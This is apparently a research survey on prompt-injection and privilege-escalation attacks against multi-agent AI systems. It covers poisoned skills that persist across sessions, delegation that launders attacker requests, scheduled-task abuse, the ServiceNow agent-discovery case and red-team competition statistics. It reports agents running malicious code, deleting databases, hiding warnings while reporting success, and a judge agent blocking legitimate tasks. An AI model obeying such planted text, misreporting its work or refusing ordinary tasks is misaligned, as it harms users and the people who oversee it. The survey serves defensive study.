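An agent's ordinary work also leaves files for later sessions. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether an attacker could use these files to connect two malicious skills. In the main example, the first skill summarises customer-support records. Its reference guide describes an extra upload as routine record-keeping, so the agent lists the upload in the summary file as a pending action. In a later session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to a support portal. The second skill contains an instruction to carry out pending actions, so the agent sends one copy to the portal and another to the attacker.

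The researchers built 30 two-part tasks of this kind. After the first part, the test harness kept the files and databases but started a new agent with no conversation history. The attacker used one of three methods. The first skill could pass on an instruction, mix in data that the second task had no right to use, or record false information for the second task to rely on. The researchers placed each method in the first skill's instructions, code or other resources, which gave 270 cases, and reported three measures:

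- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the harmful outcome occurred by any route. Storing malicious text or attempting the action was not enough.
- Attack chain success rate (ACSR) counts only runs in which the agent used both skills as the attacker intended and the harm occurred in the second session, through a file or record from the first.
- Task success rate (TSR) is the share of runs in which the agent did what the user asked in both sessions, whether or not the attack also succeeded.

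ACSR cannot be higher than ASR. If the agent leaked the data during the first session, for example, the run would count towards ASR but not ACSR. TSR is independent of both, because an agent can complete the user's work and the attacker's in the same run.

Across seven models and 1,890 runs, ASR was 64.7%, ACSR 50.2% and TSR 76.3%. In 53.0% of runs, the agent completed the user's task and the attacker also reached their goal, so a completed task was little evidence that the run was safe. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest ASR, at 77.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 46.7%, but it also completed the fewest user tasks (57.4%), so some attacks may have failed because the agent didn't finish its work, not because it resisted them.

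False information travelled between sessions most reliably, with an ACSR of 61.0%, compared with 49.5% for instructions and 40.0% for misused data. In one case, the first skill recorded an open software issue as resolved because a workaround existed, and the second published that error in a customer FAQ. Liao and colleagues suggest that false facts work well because the agent never has to accept a suspicious request. The study's ASR is not a rate of cross-capability escalation, because about 41% of the cases aimed to corrupt content, status records or software. Such corruption, as with the misleading FAQ, does not necessarily involve an unauthorised tool call.

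The researchers then tested a defence, SkillRelayGuard, on three of the agents. It records which skills influenced each file and shows the agent that history when a later session reads the file. Before certain actions, a separate model compares the proposed request with the user's task and the original materials, then advises the agent, which makes the final decision.

| Agent | ASR without → with | ACSR without → with | TSR without → with |
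|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.4% → 17.4% | 61.1% → 17.0% | 85.6% → 90.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.9% → 13.7% | 60.7% → 11.5% | 75.9% → 88.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.2% → 1.5% | 42.6% → 1.5% | 77.4% → 83.7% |
| All three | 69.5% → 10.9% | 54.8% → 10.0% | 79.6% → 87.5% |

Task success probably rose because some attacks also disrupted the user's task, so correcting a false record helped both to stop the attack and to complete the task. All these runs contained an attack, so the increase doesn't show how the defence affects ordinary use. The defence accounted for 4.3% of the tokens and 40.2% of the running time.

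A further experiment on Codex CLI tested the two parts of the defence separately. Showing the agent a file's history reduced ASR only from 77.4% to 73.3%. Reviewing each action beforehand reduced it to 25.9% when the reviewer could consult that history but the agent's context did not include it. A check on the later action can therefore work if the reviewer has access to the user's request, the original materials and a record of where the file came from. The inbox assistant's reviewer had no record of where the note came from.

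These rates apply to a powerful attacker, because the user had installed two malicious skills designed to work together and the agents ran their tools without asking for approval. Someone who can only send an email has much less control. But the attacker could not revise the skills after seeing the defence, so an adaptive attack might do better against it. GPT-5.4 was both the defence's reviewer and the judge of whether attacks had succeeded. If it failed to recognise a certain kind of harm, it could miss the same attack twice, and the defence would look stronger than it was.

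## From one agent to another through delegation

Stored text can carry an attacker's influence into a later session. Delegation can carry it to another agent within the same task. Suppose the inbox assistant can read mail and hand jobs to a second agent, but can't search files or send mail itself. The second agent handles documents and can do both. The attacker's email now asks any software reading the mailbox to have the document agent send the current supplier contract to an outside address. The run goes like this:

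1. The assistant reads the email while preparing the owner's summary.
2. It makes a delegation call that describes the job, which is to find the contract and send it to the address.
3. The harness starts the document agent with a new context. This contains the agent's system instructions and, as the user's message, the description of the job.
4. The document agent finds the contract, sends it and reports that it has finished.
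5. The assistant writes the summary the owner asked for.

The document agent received a short, clear request that its context presented as coming from its user. It never received the attacker's email. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this effect as laundering, because the attacker's request ends up looking like trusted output from a trusted agent.

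According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this commercial product turns the main agent's instruction into the user message inside a subagent, so the task looks fully authorised. In auto mode, a classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while it is still recognisable as that agent's own choice. The classifier checks again before the subagent returns its results, because the subagent may have read malicious content while working.

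Delegation also changes which tools the attacker can reach. *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that delegation hands over authority as well as data. In the example, the assistant could not have sent the contract itself, even if it had obeyed the attacker completely. A developer who gave reading and sending to separate agents for safety would have gained little, because the agent that reads can still ask the other one to send.

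Common software does little to prevent this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) compared four widely used agent frameworks and found that three had no built-in way to confine delegated authority, while the fourth had only a partial one. The paper's standard is that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything its model writes.

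A compromised subagent can also pass instructions back to its orchestrator or to other agents, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes. The attacker needs no access to the channel between the agents, because the compromised subagent relays the instructions in its ordinary messages.

### Three instruction levels

He and colleagues define instruction privilege escalation using three ordered levels:

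```
tool < user < system-effective
```

The tool level covers whatever tools return, such as files, emails and command output. The user level covers the user's messages and any task the harness presents as a user's request. The system-effective level covers system prompts, developer instructions and the standing instructions of a custom subagent. Text at this level can constrain an ordinary user's task, but it does not necessarily outrank the harness's core prompt.

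For a piece of content c, P(c) is the level at which c first enters the agent. This never changes. P_har(c, t) is the level the harness gives c when it builds the context at step t. Escalation has occurred if:

```
P_har(c, t) > P(c)
```

In the inbox example, c is the attacker's request to send the contract:

```
Assistant reads the email:           P(c) = tool
Harness starts the document agent:   P_har(c, 3) = user
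Comparison:                          user > tool
```

The request has risen one level, which He and colleagues call tool-to-user escalation. If the assistant had instead saved the request in a custom agent's standing instructions, the harness would later load it at the system-effective level, which would be tool-to-system escalation.

The harness could avoid both by treating every delegated job as a tool result, but then the document agent would have little reason to do any job. The harness has to record where each part of a job came from so that the document agent can tell which parts came from the owner.

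The starting level depends on how the text enters the context, not on the kind of file it came from. When an agent opens a README, the contents arrive at the tool level. But Codex automatically loads AGENTS.md at the user level, and Kimi and OpenCode load it at the system-effective level. An attacker who can edit that file already starts at a high level, so nothing escalates under this definition, and it misses some cases in which an attacker's text has too much authority.

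Instruction privilege escalation also includes harmless cases. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to have the document agent carry out a list of jobs from a colleague's email. The list rises from tool-level to user-level privilege, but she approved this, so it doesn't count as cross-capability escalation.

In the notation, the same content passes from one context to the next, but a delegating agent may describe the job in its own words. Someone then has to decide whether the new wording is still the attacker's request. The same causal question arises for any suspicious tool call.

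### What the higher level changed

He and colleagues tested six coding harnesses, each with one model. Their 13 attack objectives involved stealing data, tampering with a system, disrupting it or gaining remote control of it. The objectives included uploading a secret key, deleting an application's database and stopping a security monitor. Every attack began with text in a code repository, which the agent read while setting up a harmless to-do application.

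For comparison, the researchers first tried three published attack methods that left the text at the tool level. One used an ordinary injected instruction, one imitated the model's reasoning, and one imitated a user's message. The table shows the results when the harness ran every tool call without review. The second column gives the best result of these three methods, and the last two columns give the results for attacks that used delegation to reach the user level.

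| Harness and model | Objectives reached at tool level | Objectives reached through delegation | Success per attempt through delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
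| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The researchers allowed up to ten attempts at each objective and needed only one success, so the perfect scores in the third column hide large differences in reliability. For example, Claude Code failed in about 28 of 41 attempts, while Codex never failed. The attacks also reached all 13 objectives on the three harnesses that offered automatic permission review, in which a second model decides whether to allow an action.

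The paper's 97.3% success rate is an average over nine combinations of harness and permission setting, and it counts only attempts in which the text had already reached the user level. Including attempts in which the main agent did not delegate the task lowers the average to about 65%.

The 80.3% success rate for attacks that used the system-effective level, also averaged over nine combinations, covers only attempts made after a malicious subagent was in place. Putting it in place was a separate stage that succeeded between 46.2% and 100% of the time. On Kimi, for example, the first stage succeeded 84.6% of the time and the second 86.7%, so both would succeed about 73% of the time if the two were independent.

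The 80.3% also applies only to attacks in which the subagent's instructions did not openly state the harmful behaviour. When the instructions stated it openly, the attacks succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, none of them on Claude Code. A high instruction level made harmful requests more likely to succeed, but not every model obeyed them.

The experiments leave some doubt about why delegation worked so well. In one demonstration, Codex's main agent inspected a server, recognised that it contained a backdoor and refused to start it. A subagent that received the job as a user message started the server without inspecting it. He et al. attribute the difference to the message's role, but the subagent also had a new context, so it may have known less about the danger. Giving the same model the same context and changing only the message's role would separate these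 explanations.

In another case, a Claude Code subagent deleted a database and warned about it only afterward. The subagent may have trusted the request, or it may not have checked what the script would do.

### Persistent goals and scheduled tasks

Some harnesses give stored text more authority without involving a second agent. They resend a persistent goal as a user message whenever the agent stops before finishing, or send a scheduled task as a user message at a set time.

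The inbox assistant might read the attacker's email on Monday and schedule a job to send the contract on Friday. The request would then arrive at the user level, without the email that prompted it. This resembles a poisoned memory, except that the stored text is an explicit job, so it can take effect even if the owner never raises a related subject.

He and colleagues tested scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and persistent goals in Codex. The attacks reached all 13 objectives in each of the four cases. Two cases ran with unrestricted execution and two with automatic review, so the results show that the mechanism is general but cannot be used to compare the products fairly.

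Some designs avoid the problem. In Qwen Code, only the user can create a goal, so text that the agent reads can't make the agent create one. The harness also only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent retrieves the goal's text with a tool call rather than receiving it as a user message.

### Whether this is prompt injection

He et al. distinguish their attack, instruction privilege escalation, from prompt injection. In prompt injection, they write, the instruction stays at its original privilege level and the attacker tries to make the model follow it anyway. Role-confusion attacks imitate the markers of a more trusted message. In instruction privilege escalation, the harness itself gives the text a higher role, so the second model can follow the instruction hierarchy correctly and still do what the attacker wants.

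Training the document agent to distrust tool results would not help, because the request no longer looks like a tool result. The harness would have to change, or another component would have to identify where the request came from.

But the attack still starts with text an attacker planted for an agent to read, and it works only if that text leads the agent to delegate a task, store a goal or schedule a job. This is indirect prompt injection under the usual definition. The results support that reading. On Claude Code with unrestricted execution, every attempt that reached the user level succeeded, so all the failures happened while the attacker's text was still at the tool level.

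The researchers' strongest point is that the first step can be legitimate, because delegating part of a project's setup breaks no obvious rule. The agent may therefore accept a delegation that it would have refused as a direct request to do harm. Even so, instruction privilege escalation is more accurately described as something that can happen after an injection than as an alternative to it. A system that resists the first step is protected from the second, though resisting only openly harmful requests may not be enough.

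### False reports between agents

Triedman and colleagues also claim that their attack differs from ordinary indirect injection. It targets the reports that agents use to coordinate, such as progress updates and error messages. An orchestrator reads these reports to decide which agent should act next. If a file-reading agent passes on a false error from a malicious file, the orchestrator may try to work around the error by calling an agent that can run code.

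The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with models from 2024. In the main test, a malicious web page led to code that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% across five arrangements of agents, but simple means of its own rates for each model would run from 48.5% to 76.5%. Individual results ranged from 2% to 100%.

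Three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in the four arrangements where the researchers tried them. The new attack worked much better than those templates, but this doesn't show that these systems resist indirect injection in general. The new attack is itself indirect injection under the broad definition, because its false error is planted text that changes what an agent does.

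Systems using GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the arrangement, when the request arrived through another agent's report. The Gemini results are weaker evidence that the route matters, because those models ran the code in about 40% of direct requests.

When one agent refused, the system was not always protected. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent labelled the code as malicious but reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warning, and the orchestrator told it to run the code.

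### Whether agents trust each other too readily

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models treat requests from other agents differently. They tried to make 18 models install malware through agents with command-line access. Seventeen did so when a hostile user asked, 15 when the instruction came from a poisoned document, and all 18 when another agent asked.

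In the last result, the difference between a document and another agent comes from only three models, because the other 15 followed instructions from both. The study's percentages are shares of models compromised, so they do not show how often an attack on any one model would succeed. The models date from July 2025 or earlier.

A more recent experiment had a very different result. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a system in which one agent retrieved documents, another judged whether to approve a task and a third carried it out. The attacker planted a false approval in a document. The retrieving agent passed on a summary of it, and the judging agent had no information about the claim's source.

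None of the unsafe tasks went ahead in 72 trials, even with the system's separate authorisation checks turned off. The judging agent treated the false approval as suspicious. However, it also blocked 59.3% of the legitimate tasks that came with the same kind of approval, so an attacker could have disrupted the system without taking control of it.

These results are compatible because the receiving agents had different jobs. Safin and colleagues' agent had to decide whether a task was safe, while the document agent in the inbox example has to complete whatever task it receives. The researchers also tested only one model, Gemma 4 31B, and did not adapt the false approval after it failed. A second attack in the study succeeded every time when there were no authorisation checks, but the researchers had replaced the judging agent with a program that always forged an approval, so this result does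 not show how easily a model is persuaded.

### Attack routes in a six-agent system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested prompt injection on a system that analysed financial documents using an orchestrator and five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They defined 14 attack vectors in four categories and tried 50 attack texts for each vector. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

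| Category | Vectors | Success rate | Most successful vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection by a user | 3 | 19% | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions (22%) |
| Indirect injection through tool outputs | 4 | 43% | Poisoned documents (48%) |
| Injection through messages between agents | 4 | 31% | Poisoned responses (36%) |
| Cascades through the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | Misdirected tasks (32%) |

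Instructions in responses from an external API succeeded in 44% of attempts, the second-highest rate for a single vector. In a cascade, the attacker uses the orchestrator to spread one compromise, for instance by having it send a sensitive task to an agent without the necessary safeguards. Cascades succeeded less often than attacks through tool outputs, but one success could affect the whole workflow.

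Messages between agents had the lower success rate, so these figures do not support the idea that agents always trust each other more than they trust tools. Some message attacks also, by definition, start from an agent that is already compromised. If the 31% was measured with that agent already compromised, an outside attacker would have to succeed twice. Assuming the two steps are independent, the category averages give a chance of 43% × 31%, or about 13%.

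The rates are high estimates for the systems tested, because Paul and Nandy reported only the highest of three models' rates for each vector and revised attack texts that failed in early rounds. They tested older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. A newer model might resist more of these attacks, but an attacker who could keep revising the texts might succeed more often.

### Agent discovery in ServiceNow

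The same problem has appeared in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI system for business tasks such as handling help-desk tickets. The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had found an attack on it. Now Assist agents can find and call other agents when they can't complete a task alone.

Costello created an account that could submit tickets but not read other people's. He submitted a ticket with planted instructions, then used an administrator's account to ask an agent, which normally categorised tickets, to process it. The instructions led this agent to recruit a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket's contents into Costello's own ticket. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user an administrator's role or sent data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was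 on throughout.

Both agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the attacker who had written the ticket. The system would have denied the attacker access to the confidential ticket, but it granted that access to the administrator's agent. Some of these tests, unlike the inbox attack, also involved classic privilege escalation.

Three default settings made the attack possible. The available models supported agent discovery, the system put agents deployed in the same place on one team, and it made newly published agents discoverable. The attack also required tools that could act without a person's approval. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different jobs on separate teams.

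ServiceNow updated its documentation to explain the risks, and told AppOmni that the system was working as intended. This is true in the narrow sense that agents are supposed to recruit each other and use the permissions of the person they work for. But the administrator had asked only for help with a ticket, and she had not authorised copying a confidential record to another user. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. Its demonstration shows that the attack worked under these settings, but not how often it would work or how many customers used those settings.

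## How often the attacks succeed

Most disclosed attacks, including AppOmni's on ServiceNow, show that an escalation can happen but not how often. Researchers who have measured the frequency report success rates from 0% to 100%. The rates vary partly because the researchers tested different models and attacks, and partly because they counted attempts and successes differently.

### What a success rate counts

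In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) invited the public to attack 13 models. Their results for the most and least resistant models depend heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, out of 37 | 35.1% | 100% |
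| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, hidden or not | 1% to 3% | about 16% |
| Attacks that had already beaten some model and also worked on this one | 2.5% | 45% |

The first row counts every attempt, including participants' failed early drafts. The second counts a scenario as broken if any attempt on it worked, so that figure can only rise with more attempts. The third row leaves out the competition's usual requirement that a successful attack leave no trace in the agent's reply to the user. It comes closest to a rate of escalation, because an unauthorised call is an escalation whether or not the agent mentions it.

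Studies also differ in how many tries the attacker gets. For example, He and colleagues allowed ten tries at each objective, so their delegated attacks on Claude Code could reach every objective even though most tries failed. Some tests use a fixed set of attack texts, which newer models may have learned to resist. Others let a person or a program revise the text after each failure, so the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. Success rates also depend on where the test starts. STAC's rates above 90% come from tests that begin with a chain of calls already under way.

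A test can also count an attack as successful when the model proposes a harmful call, or only when harm follows. If the inbox assistant tries to email a stranger and the harness blocks the call, the first kind of test records a successful attack and the second a failed one. A test that checks only for email calls would miss the assistant leaking the contract through a web request.

### Two early benchmarks

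InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both published in 2024, influenced many later tests. InjecAgent combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. In each case, a tool that the user needs returns an instruction to use a different tool, so every successful attack takes the agent from reading data to acting. Some attacks do direct harm, such as making an unwanted payment. Others steal data by retrieving it and then sending it to the attacker. The tools are simulated, so a success means only that the model made the call. GPT-4, running as a ReAct agent, followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases, and more forceful wording nearly doubled that rate.

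AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases in four simulated environments. The environments change as the agent works, so the benchmark can check afterwards whether money moved or a message went out. It also records whether the agent finished the user's task, which exposes defences that stop attacks by making the agent useless. The original attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents of the time.

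Some current models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna, resist almost all of these older attacks. But these two models failed far more often when Choi et al. and Chang et al. used different kinds of attack. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo may therefore reflect the age of the attacks more than the safety of the agent.

### The public competition

The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. They designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In 18 scenarios the agent had tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

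Each scenario began partway through a conversation, after a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The participant wrote one piece of the content the agent would read next, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. The agent then had one turn, which could include several tool calls. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the attacker's chosen action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed the attack.

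The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. They beat each of the 13 models at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), followed by two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

On average, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with specialised tools, 3.13% on computer-use agents and 2.51% on coding agents. The researchers suggest that the rate was lowest for coding agents because the coding scenarios, built from real coding sessions, looked more like the models' safety training data. If so, the lower rate may not extend to unfamiliar coding environments. Two models failed most often at computer use rather than with specialised tools: Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%).

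The published error ranges are narrow, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for specialised tools, but they reflect only the number of attempts. A few skilled participants had a large influence on the results, and people reused texts that worked, so a competition with different participants could give quite different rates.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and that correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

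#### Attacks that worked on several models

The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most susceptible model, and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

Attacks that beat a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. Of the 2,679 attacks in this set, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Most of the attacks came from weaker models, so a set with more from strong models would have produced higher transfer rates.

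One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies. The three most successful, "Fake Chain of Thought", "Request to Disable Critical and Safety-Oriented Thoughts" and "Offer Reward and Punishment", worked in 4.3%, 4.1% and 4.0% of attempts. The average was 3.2%, so even the best strategy made less difference than the choice of model.

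#### How far the rates apply

The harmful actions were closely related to the agent's task. For an attack to succeed, for example, an agent checking for urgent email had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, and a coding agent asked to fix a bug had to insert a backdoor. Both attacks move the agent from reading to acting, but the actions are closer to the original task than those in the inbox attack, which turns a request for a summary into a file search and an email to a stranger. The researchers left the effect of this difference to future work. If Rashidi is right that injection works better when the attacker's action resembles the user's task, the success rate for less related actions would be lower than 4.82%.

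Participants also knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation before they wrote anything, and they knew the exact call and arguments they had to produce. Gray Swan had asked providers to turn off their additional filters. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn.

That description understates the risk from an attacker with access to the same agent, who can practise in private and send only a text that has already worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half succeeded again. If an attacker can closely reproduce the victim's setup, the chance of success may therefore be nearer 50% than 0.5%.

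### Repeated attempts

An attacker who sends many emails needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With a success rate of 0.5% and 100 attempts, this gives:

```
1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39
```

A model that resists 99.5% of attempts would therefore still have about a 39% chance of failing at least once.

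Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, which used very strong attacks. The middle column below shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
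| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100. One likely reason is that an average hides differences between targets. Suppose attacks succeed 9.4% of the time against half the targets and never against the other half. The average success rate is 4.7%, but no number of attempts will break more than half the targets.

The competition shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of succeeding, participants would have been expected to break about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Some scenarios attracted more attempts than others, which may account for part of the gap.

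Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. If a company gives the same assistant to 100 employees, an email that works on one employee's assistant will probably work on many others. In that case, the formula would give the right average number of victims but underestimate the chance of a very large loss.

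### Where a chain stops

The steps of a chain call for a different calculation. As with a poisoned memory, the overall success rate is the product of the stage rates, each counting only the runs that reached that stage. For the original inbox attack:

```
P(contract sent) = P(email read)
                 × P(files searched | email read)
                 × P(contract sent | files searched)
```

Suppose that in 100 runs the assistant reads the email every time, searches the files in 20 runs and sends the contract in 12 of those 20. The rates for the three steps are 100%, 20% and 60%, and their product is 12%. Multiplying the overall rates for searching (20%) and sending (12%) would instead give 2.4%, which is five times too low because a model that has obeyed the first half of an instruction is much more likely than usual to obey the second.

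The same calculation applies to the competition's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the conditions in about 53% of those, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured the stages of an attack separately. They put a random code, the canary, in each planted text and recorded how far it travelled through four stages:

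- **Exposed:** the code appeared in a tool's result.
- **Persisted:** an agent wrote the code to memory.
- **Relayed:** a second agent read it from memory.
- **Executed:** the code appeared in the arguments of an outgoing call.

The study ran 950 trials with five models, including 256 without an attack. In the main relay test, one agent summarised a poisoned web page and a second used the summary. With no added defence, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's chat model carried the code planted in the page through all four stages every time. GPT-5-mini wrote it to memory in three of 20 runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of 40. Claude's summaries removed the code, so the second agent had nothing to refuse, which a final success rate of zero would not have shown.

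Claude was less reliable as the second agent. When GPT-4o-mini had written the poisoned memory, Claude Haiku acted on it in two of three runs. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour as the second agent depended on which model had written the memory. In a test with a poisoned PDF, it sent the code in none of three runs when another copy of GPT-4o-mini had written the memory, but in all three when DeepSeek had. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. Three runs prove little, but the results suggest that a stage's success rate in one system may not predict its rate in another.

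#### Permission escalation in 2 of 132 runs

In one scenario, the agent was instructed to raise its own privileges and then take an action that required the higher privileges. This attack succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs (1.5%), once with DeepSeek and once with GPT-5-mini. It resembles classic privilege escalation more than the inbox attack does.

Wang and Zhang attribute the low rate mainly to their planted text, which made an openly hostile request in two steps, rather than to resistance to privilege escalation. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this explanation, because it followed every injection in the other three text scenarios but none in this one. The study doesn't show whether the wording or the request itself made the difference, but testing several wordings of the same request would help.

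The low rate also distorts the models' averages. DeepSeek failed in 17 of 68 runs overall, or 25%, but its failure rate in each scenario was close to either 0% or 100%. It resisted all 24 attacks through poisoned memory, obeyed all eight attacks through tool results and all eight in the relay test, and failed in one of 28 permission-escalation runs. Giving the four scenarios equal weight would raise its average failure rate to 51%.

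The canary is also an imperfect marker. A summary could drop the code but keep the instruction, and the run would look clean. Conversely, a legitimate report that quoted the poisoned page could put the code in an outgoing call, which meets the study's definition of a successful attack.

### How the channel changes the rate

DeepSeek's results suggest that how text reaches an agent can matter as much as which model the agent uses. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested this with OpenClaw, an agent that works with its user's files, accounts and chat services. OpenClaw ran on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

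The attacker had five goals, and each is clearly outside an ordinary request to read a message or document:

- find wallet information in local files and email it out
- turn off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run a script
- email a summary of private messages to a stranger
- transfer cryptocurrency

The researchers used a language model to judge each run and also checked for real effects, such as a sent email or a changed security setting. The table shows the success rate for each channel.

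| Channel | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial pages | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
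| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The email, document and tutorial rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same ten attack techniques and five goals. GLM-5 carried out the attacker's goal in half of the document cases, 6% of the email cases and none of the tutorial cases. Testing only one of these channels would have given a misleading picture of the model.

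OpenClaw's harness labelled tool results as tool results, but it gave messages from group chat members the user role. A stranger in a group chat could therefore give the agent orders as its owner would. This worked even when the stranger had no permission to message the agent privately. In the terms that He and colleagues use, the stranger's text entered at the user level, so a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly could still have obeyed it.

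This decision accounts for most of Claude Opus 4.6's failures. The model failed in 18 of 169 cases, and 15 of those failures came from group chats. Without the group-chat cases, its failure rate would fall from 10.7% to 1.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would fall only from 29.6% to 22.7%. Changing the harness would therefore reduce the failure rate of an agent built on Claude by a much larger proportion than that of one built on Gemini.

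The repository results are serious but imprecise, since four successes in four cases are compatible with a true rate of around 50%. The attacker's instructions were in code that the agent fetched or installed, so the model may not have needed to obey a written request. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error for any channel, and they did not adapt their fixed attacks to each model.

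### Scoring one call or a whole run

Live tests like this are slow to build. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) used a quicker method for their benchmark, b3. They froze an agent just before one call to its model, inserted an attack into the context and scored only the model's next output. They call this frozen moment a "threat snapshot". The benchmark covers ten applications, each with three levels of protection.

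The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to break the ten applications. They produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. The researchers kept the 210 strongest and ran each one five times on 34 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, these attacks averaged 0.56 against the models used in the game. The weaker attacks that the researchers released publicly averaged 0.18, so a tester who used only these would measure much lower vulnerability.

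Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones, but turning on a model's reasoning usually helped. In the competition, the repeated attacks also worked slightly less often on Kimi K2 with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%). The overall b3 score is not a rate of escalation, because it also covers attacks by hostile users and attacks that change only the model's text.

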